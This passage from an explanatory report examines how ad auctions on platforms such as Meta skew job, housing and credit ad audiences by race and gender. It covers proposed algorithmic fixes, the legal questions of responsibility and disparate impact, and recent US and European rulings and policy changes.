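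A platform could avoid most of these obstacles by splitting the budget itself. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta already estimates race for VRS and divides budgets between campaigns for advertisers who request it. An advertiser can also spend part of its money outside online advertising. Corpus and Koenecke cite a health-insurance programme in Georgia that missed its enrolment targets after spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on Google and Meta ads. Outside auditors suggested that the programme work with libraries and faith groups.

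### Bidding for equal outcomes

With a budget split, the hospital decides how much to spend on each group, and its bids follow from that. Bidding software can instead set bids to reach the audience the hospital wants. Those bids have to differ between groups, because equal bids produce equal outcomes only at a very high price.

In the two-district market, a single bid wins equally in both districts only if it is at least $20 CPM, which wins every auction. The average price is then $7.50 CPM, and the hospital's $4.80 runs out after 640 impressions. Livni Navon and colleagues give a similar example with 100 people and a budget of $5. An advertiser who must bid the same for both groups and reach them equally can expect to reach about 21 people, while one who may vary the bids reaches 50.

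They show that the cheapest way to meet a target for one group is to adjust the cut-off price by group:

**Cut-off price = [value of the person + β × (g − μ)] ÷ α**

Here μ is the share of the audience that the group should have, and g is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. β measures how much value the advertiser loses by meeting the target. If the advertiser would meet the target anyway, β is zero and everyone has the same cut-off. As before, α is the extra value that one more dollar would buy.

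Suppose the hospital requires at least half of its impressions to go to white viewers, who are under-represented at the common bid of $8. With a budget of $4.80, α is about 122 impressions per dollar and β is 0.4. In both districts, the software bids about $9.80 CPM for each white viewer (1.2 ÷ 122 dollars) and about $6.53 CPM for each Black viewer (0.8 ÷ 122 dollars). It wins about 588 impressions from each group.

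| How the hospital spends $4.80 | Impressions | Black share |
|---|---|---|
| One bid of $8 | 1,200 | 60% |
| Equal budgets for the two districts | 1,183 | 55% |
| Bids that vary by race | 1,176 | 50% |
| Bids that vary by district | 1,131 | 50% |
| One bid of $20 until the money runs out | 640 | 50% |

If the hospital balances its audience, it loses 2% of its impressions when the software can bid by race and 6% when it can bid only by district. Bidding by district loses more because a higher bid in B also raises the price paid for Black viewers there, and a lower bid in A misses white viewers who would have been cheap. But to bid by race, the software must know or guess each viewer's race and set bids by it, which many people would think the law should prevent.

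Livni Navon and colleagues prove that their algorithm can come as close as the advertiser likes to the best possible result if the prices are known in advance. It meets the budget and the target on average, but clicks are partly random, so a particular campaign may miss them. The researchers also describe a version for prices that become known only as the auctions run. The guaranteed limit on how far this version misses the target shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of auctions, so halving the limit takes about sixteen times as many auctions.

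The researchers tested the method in simulations based on census survey data from California. They measured gender and assumed that a click from a woman cost 10% more than a click from a man. The software reached men and women in proportion and gave the advertiser at least as much value as a single bid did. However, it sometimes met the target for women by choosing women who didn't work in the industry the employer was recruiting for, so meeting an audience target doesn't guarantee qualified people an equal chance.

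The calculation also treats rivals' bids as fixed. If many employers used such software, they would all raise their bids for the group that was already expensive to reach, and the price would rise further. Livni Navon and colleagues leave the effect on the market to future work.

### Changing the rules of the auction

Celis and colleagues design an auction in which the platform sets a minimum and a maximum for each group's share of an advertiser's audience. The platform can exempt advertisers who have good reason to target one group. It then chooses the rule that earns it the most money within those limits. Celis and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about bids, this rule adds a fixed amount to an advertiser's score for some groups, subtracts a fixed amount for others, and shows the ad with the highest adjusted score.

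In a simplified version, the platform adds $4 CPM to the hospital's bid in District B and subtracts $2 in District A. The hospital still bids $8 everywhere, but it competes as if it had bid $12 in B and $6 in A, and it wins 600 impressions in each district. If a rival bids $10 in B, the hospital wins. Under a second-price rule it pays $6, the lowest bid that would have won, because the added $4 brings that bid level with the rival's $10. Without the adjustment, the rival would have won and paid $8. In this auction the platform loses $2 CPM, the rival loses its slot, and the hospital gets a discount.

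Celis and colleagues tested their rule on records of advertisers' bids from Yahoo. Each advertiser reached the different types of user evenly, the size of its audience changed little, and the platform lost less than 5% of its revenue. The test used past bids and did not measure the race or gender of the people who saw ads. Advertisers might also bid differently once they knew the new rule. The rule also requires the platform to know which group each user belongs to.

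Chawla and Jagadeesan avoid that last requirement. Their rule, inverse-proportional allocation, uses the bids to set each ad's chance of being shown, instead of always showing the highest bidder's ad. It starts every ad at 100%, then reduces the chances until they add up to 100%, with the largest reductions for the lowest bids. With bids of $10, $5 and $1 and the standard setting, the three ads have chances of 67%, 33% and zero.

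Each employer valued the job-seekers Alice and Bob almost equally, but under the usual rule one of them was certain to see a given job and the other had no chance. Under the new rule, with bids of $5.05 and $5.00, Alice has a 50.2% chance of seeing the first job and Bob has a 49.8% chance.

The rule guarantees that if no advertiser's bids for two people differ by more than a factor of λ, the two people's chances of seeing any given ad differ by at most 1 − λ^(−2ℓ), where ℓ is a setting the platform chooses. With a lower ℓ, the platform treats people more alike but shows more low-value ads. The table applies the two formulas that Chawla and Jagadeesan prove to bids that differ by no more than 10%.

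| Setting ℓ | Largest possible difference in chances | Smallest possible value of ads shown, compared with the top-bid rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 points | 62% |
| 1 | 17 points | 75% |
| 2 | 32 points | 85% |

These are worst cases. On Yahoo's data, the rule kept over 90% of the value for many settings and as much as 98% for some. It also works better with many bidders than a simpler rule that shows each ad with probability proportional to its bid. If one advertiser bids $10 and a hundred others bid $1 each, the simpler rule shows the $10 ad 9% of the time, while inverse-proportional allocation shows it 90% of the time.

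But the guarantee depends on advertisers' bids already being fair. When rivals bid twice as much for one person as for another, as they do on average between the two districts, the setting of 1 allows a difference of up to 75 points. The rule does little about large differences in bids, but it stops an auction from exaggerating small ones, so it would have helped when a 20-cent gap between the districts made the hospital's audience 80% Black.

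*ProportionNet* (Kuo, Ostuni and colleagues, 2020) trains a neural network to choose the winners and prices in an ad auction. Training rewards revenue and penalises the network when similar users have different chances of seeing a category of ads. A platform could set a stricter limit on that difference for job ads than for shoe ads. The network learns to avoid the penalty, but training doesn't guarantee that it always will, so the result is only approximately fair. Somebody also still has to decide how similar any two users are.

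Platforms have reasons to resist all of these changes. Livni Navon and colleagues argue for changing the bids and leaving the auction alone, because a new auction would be expensive to design and install and harder for advertisers to understand. It might also suit one definition of fairness and rule out others.

As a smaller change, Imana and colleagues suggest letting users switch off relevance predictions for housing, job and credit ads while keeping them for other ads. This would deal with the platform's part in the skew for users who opted out, but competing advertisers would still bid more for some users than for others.

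### When a correction shows the ad to fewer people

A platform can also remove a skew by showing fewer ads to the group that sees more of them, without showing more to the other group. Researchers call this levelling down. If the platform halved the hospital's bid in District A to $4 and left its $8 bid in District B alone, the hospital would win 400 impressions in each district, and the variance would be zero. But Black viewers would see the ad 400 times instead of 720, and white viewers, the group the correction was meant to help, would see it 400 times instead of 480. Half of the hospital's money would go unspent.

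Baumann and colleagues simulated simplified ad markets. According to Imana and colleagues, the simulations showed that fairness rules can lower exposure for everyone unless they also require that the total number of impressions doesn't fall. The settlement with Meta contains no such requirement.

Tests of the hair-product ad suggest that the risk is real. In four of the six tests, both groups being compared saw less of the ad when VRS was on. Three of those tests compared men with women, and one compared Black with white users. In a fifth test, one group lost many viewers and the other didn't gain a similar number. The researchers miscalculated the reach and cost figures for men in these tests in the first published version of the study, but they have since corrected them and say their conclusions still hold. Six tests of one ad can't show how often VRS levels down, and this ad was likely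 to be skewed to begin with.

A smaller audience may sometimes be acceptable if it is less skewed. An employer with one vacancy and plenty of applicants may care more about who hears of the job than about how many do. But equal access to fewer ads is a poor remedy for someone looking for a flat.

Imana and colleagues recommend that VRS never show an ad fewer times than the ordinary system would. This would protect viewers, but someone would have to pay for the more expensive impressions. The researchers suggest that Meta could share the cost by changing how it scores or prices ads for housing, jobs and credit. In the two-district market, Meta could give the hospital its 1,200 balanced impressions for the original $4.80 and pay the other 60 cents itself. Ebadolahi wants platforms to at least tell advertisers what a correction costs them, which Meta doesn't do.

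## Who is responsible when nobody chose the skew

The hospital's balanced audience costs an extra 60 cents, and who should pay it depends partly on who is responsible for the skew. In the two-district market, the hospital bid the same for everyone, its rivals bid according to what they sell, and Meta ranked every ad by the same rule. So one possible answer is that nobody is to blame. Other possible answers are that the platform or the advertiser is responsible.

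### The market as a defence

The same thing happens offline. If the hospital buys space in the cheaper of two local newspapers, and that paper's readers are mostly Black, the ad's audience will be too. Few people would accuse the hospital or either newspaper of discrimination. Rival advertisers also have ordinary reasons for their bids. A company that sells children's products wants to reach parents and would pay the same for parents of any race. Correcting the skew would take ad slots away from companies that offered more for them.

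This is a good defence only of skew caused by rival bids. In the college-ad experiments, both ads in each pair faced the same rivals, so their bids can't explain why the ads' audiences differed. The newspaper comparison is also limited, because Meta decides which ad to show each person, while a newspaper doesn't decide which of its readers will see a page. Meta also designed the auction, and it showed with VRS that it could run the auction differently.

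### The case against the platform

The Equal Rights Center (ERC), a civil rights organisation in Washington, D.C., is suing Meta, which it accuses of steering college ads by race (*ERC v. Meta Complaint*, 2025). ERC argues that Meta and the advertiser choose the target audience together, but that Meta alone controls delivery. Meta also sets most of the bids, predicts users' responses and keeps the records.

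An economic argument supports the same conclusion. In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. The hospital would have to pay for an expensive audit and still wouldn't see any rival bids, whereas Meta has the auction records and has already built VRS.

A platform can control its ad auction without causing every outcome. Correcting a skew caused by rival bids also costs somebody money, and a platform that is liable for every gap has a reason to avoid that cost by showing the ad to fewer people in the group that sees it more, instead of to more people in the group that sees it less.

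### The case against the advertiser

The hospital chose the budget and the objective, and it benefits when the software buys the cheapest impressions. The state agency's two Google campaigns suggest that such choices can affect an audience's gender mix. An employer also has duties to applicants that Meta doesn't have, and it would be odd if the employer could escape them by letting software do the recruiting.

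The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) warns employers in its guidance that they are responsible if an algorithm they use discriminates, even by accident. Its survey, *Onderzoek onder werkgevers naar werving- en selectie-algoritmes*, found that 96% of Dutch employers advertise vacancies through platforms such as LinkedIn, but that employers hardly ever check such systems for fairness.

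The case for holding advertisers responsible is weakest when they can't find out about the skew. Meta reports viewers' gender, so an employer has little excuse for ignoring a heavily male audience, but the hospital gets no such report on race. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens has supported requiring employers to make sure the algorithms they buy don't discriminate, and requiring suppliers to explain how their software selects people. In 2024, the Dutch Senate rejected the bill that contained these requirements.

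A court can hold both the advertiser and the platform liable. It would ask whether each defendant's own conduct broke the law, rather than which of them contributed more.

### Intent and disparate impact

US law distinguishes intentional discrimination, treating people worse because of their race, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice burdens one group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, a North Carolina power company, required a high-school diploma or certain test scores for its better jobs. The rule applied to everyone but excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company couldn't show that the rule was related to job performance.

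A skew caused by rival bids will rarely count as intentional discrimination. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for military veterans, nearly all of whom were men. Massachusetts knew that the preference would hurt women, but the Court held that intent means acting because of such an effect, not merely in spite of it. By that standard, a hospital that learns that its audience is skewed but keeps its low bids hasn't intentionally discriminated. The market defence is therefore strong against a claim of intent, unless the software uses race or a stand-in for it.

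It works less well against a claim of disparate impact, because the law on disparate impact exists to deal with neutral practices. For housing, HUD (2023), the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, reinstated a test with three steps:

1. The person suing shows that a practice has a discriminatory effect, or predictably will.
2. The defendant shows that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and non-discriminatory interest.
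3. The person suing can still win by showing that another practice would serve that interest with a less discriminatory effect.

Rival bids make even the first step of a disparate-impact claim difficult. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact but required plaintiffs to trace a racial gap to the defendant's own policy. Meta could argue that other advertisers caused the gap. A plaintiff could respond that Meta's policy is to buy the cheapest impressions first, and that a different policy would have produced a different audience even with the same rival bids. No US court has settled which argument is right.

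### Is saving money a justification?

Suppose a landlord advertises flats in the two districts with the prices reversed, so that rivals bid up to $20 CPM in mostly Black District A and up to $10 in District B. A single bid of $8 now produces an audience that is 40% Black, ten percentage points below the baseline. The landlord, or the landlord's bidding software, has several alternatives.

| Practice | Spending | Impressions | Average CPM | Black share |
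|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bid of $8 | $4.80 | 1,200 | $4.00 | 40% |
| Bids that vary by race | $4.80 | 1,176 | $4.08 | 50% |
| Bids that vary by district | $4.80 | 1,131 | $4.24 | 50% |
| One bid of $20 | $15.00 | 2,000 | $7.50 | 50% |

Saving money is probably a legitimate interest. In the 2015 case, the Supreme Court said that businesses must have room to respond to market conditions. But cost doesn't excuse intentional discrimination. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the city made female employees pay more into their pensions because women live longer on average, and the Court rejected the extra cost of women's pensions as a defence. A landlord likewise couldn't justify deliberately bidding less for Black renters by saying they cost more to reach, but a landlord who makes one bid for everyone isn't doing that.

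The harder question is whether a less harmful practice would serve the same interest, which depends on how the court describes that interest. If the landlord wants to fill the flats at a reasonable cost, bidding by district does this for 6% more per impression. If the landlord wants the cheapest impressions available, no alternative can qualify, because the single bid is by definition the cheapest plan. Accepting that second description would make the last step of the test pointless.

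In 2020, HUD issued a rule that would have favoured defendants. It named profit as an example of a valid interest and required the alternative to be equally effective without imposing materially greater costs. Under that rule, the landlord could have argued that 6% was material. A federal court blocked the rule before it took effect, and the 2023 rule has no such limit on cost.

The cheapest balanced plan in the table sets bids by race, which invites a claim of intentional discrimination. Bidding by district avoids that, but Facebook doesn't let housing advertisers target such small areas. The single high bid uses neither race nor district but nearly doubles the price. Meta can also use VRS, which adjusts bids without receiving each viewer's race, but the landlord can't. The platform is therefore more legally exposed than the advertiser on the question of alternatives.

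### From the 2019 charge to the 2022 settlement

The federal government has once taken the position that the platform is responsible. In March 2019, days after Facebook settled private lawsuits over its targeting tools, HUD charged it with violating the Fair Housing Act through both ad targeting and ad delivery. HUD alleged that even when an advertiser wanted a diverse audience, Facebook's system would not show the ad to one if it predicted that certain groups were more likely to respond.

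Facebook chose to have a federal court hear the case, so HUD passed it to the Justice Department, which sued in Manhattan in June 2022. The department alleged disparate impact and also intentional discrimination, on the grounds that Meta's algorithms relied on protected characteristics. It announced a settlement at the same time, so no judge ruled on whether Meta's ad delivery had broken the law. Meta denied wrongdoing, Reuters (2022) reported, and agreed to pay $115,054, the largest penalty the law allowed.

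The Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, describes VRS as a remedy for disparities caused by Meta's personalisation algorithms. But the settlement's targets apply to a disparity whatever its cause. In practice, this made Meta responsible for correcting skew in housing ads caused by rival bids as well as by its own predictions.

That obligation appears to have ended. When the two sides agreed on targets for VRS in 2023, the Justice Department said that court oversight would run through June 27, 2026. Unless the court extended it, the settlement no longer binds Meta as of December 2026. It is unclear whether Meta still runs VRS voluntarily, as it did for job and credit ads. Without regular reviews, outsiders would have to buy test ads to find out.

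### How federal agencies retreated in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to limit their use of disparate impact as much as the law allowed. The order's effects differ by type of ad.

In January, HUD (2026) proposed deleting its disparate-impact rule for housing and leaving the matter to the courts. It reopened the proposal for comment in August. HUD already gives priority to claims of intentional discrimination and has revoked earlier guidance, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Deleting the rule wouldn't abolish liability, because the courts recognise disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act itself, as Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) points out. Renters and civil rights groups could still sue,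 but they would have to rely on court decisions for the details of the test.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) went further on credit, issuing a final rule in April 2026 that declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover disparate impact. The rule took effect on July 21. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the Bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. A lender whose ads reach few Black borrowers because of rival bids now faces little risk of enforcement by the Bureau. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the rule on October 29.

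For jobs, Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment statute in 1991, so no agency can remove it. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that statute, decided in September 2025 to close its pending disparate-impact cases, leaving workers to sue for themselves. They might have trouble suing Meta, because the statute covers employers, employment agencies and unions, and an ad platform isn't obviously any of these.

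In December 2025, the Justice Department also removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Education Department did the same for schools in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

HUD set out the reasoning in August, when it proposed a similar change for organisations it funds. It argues that disparate-impact liability pushes organisations to balance outcomes by race, which is itself a form of intentional discrimination, and that an organisation may be liable for a disparity it couldn't know about without investigating. Both points apply to advertising, since the hospital can't see its audience's race and the cheapest way to balance the audience is to bid by race. They are weaker objections to holding Meta responsible, because Meta has the data and can correct a skew without sorting individual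 viewers by race. Changing a budget or an objective doesn't require knowing anyone's race either.

State law partly fills the gap. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

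### The college-ads suit and platform immunity

ERC brought its case under District of Columbia law, to which the federal changes don't apply. It alleges that Meta steers for-profit college ads to Black users and public college ads to white users. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* describes it as one of the few suits that concern only delivery, not targeting.

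In July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court refused to dismiss the suit. In her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, she accepted that ERC could sue under the D.C. Human Rights Act, which bars businesses from denying people full and equal enjoyment of a service because of race. The act covers businesses with no premises in the city, so it can apply directly to a platform without proof that the platform is a lender or an employer.

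Meta argued that ERC had alleged neither intent nor an unjustified disparate impact. Williams held that ERC had alleged enough by naming a specific practice, the delivery algorithm, and connecting it to a racial disparity. She did not consider whether Meta might have a justification or whether rival bids might explain the disparity, and Meta can still raise both. Paired ads would be useful evidence for ERC on the question of rival bids.

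ERC also accuses Meta of deceiving consumers by telling them it matches ads to people by relevance and value, when it steers some ads partly by race. Under D.C. consumer law, ERC doesn't have to prove that Meta meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was misled. This claim doesn't depend on disparate impact law.

Meta's broadest defence was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 federal law that stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what other people post. Meta argued that it couldn't be liable for showing the ads because the colleges wrote them. Williams rejected this, reasoning that the immunity covers only harms that originate in other people's content, and that ERC's complaint is about whom Meta shows the ads to, not the ads' content. It made no difference that Meta would have had no ads to steer without the colleges.

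A California appeals court reached a similar result in *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), which concerned gender and age in insurance advertising. Meta has done better when the complaint is about the ads themselves. According to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads*, a judge threw out a suit over fraudulent property ads after Meta invoked Section 230, though other courts have allowed suits over fake ads.

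Williams's order is an early trial-court ruling, and she had to assume that ERC's allegations were true. Neither the US Supreme Court nor D.C.'s highest court has decided the question. The case still appears to be undecided, so no US court has yet found after a trial that Meta's ad delivery discriminates by race.

### The Dutch decision on job ads

A European equality body has gone further, though in a case about gender. On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated in how it showed job ads to Dutch Facebook users, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. Indirect discrimination is the European counterpart of disparate impact.

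The complaint came from Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, and relied on tests by the campaign group Global Witness. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the bureau, described the tests in an October 2026 interview with Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. Global Witness paid to advertise real vacancies on Facebook with gender-neutral words and pictures. After about a week, Facebook had shown jobs for electricians and mechanics mostly to men, and jobs for teachers and hairdressers mostly to women.

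Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. According to Bannor, Meta also acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm uses gender, along with age, location and interests. The institute held that Meta had a duty of care towards Dutch users. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the institute concluded Meta should have monitored its algorithm and adjusted it to prevent the stereotyping.

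When a company has a duty to monitor for skew, lack of intent is a poor defence. The exact cause also matters less, because a platform that checks its results can see a skew whether it came from predictions or from rival bids. The institute has therefore said that employers are responsible for the algorithms they use and Meta for the one it runs, but its decisions aren't legally binding.

Global Witness could measure only gender and age, and the institute found no discrimination by age. Bannor suspects that race and migration background also matter, but the tests could not show whether they do. In late 2025 France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, likewise found that Meta's algorithms discriminated unlawfully and gave the company three months to fix the problem.
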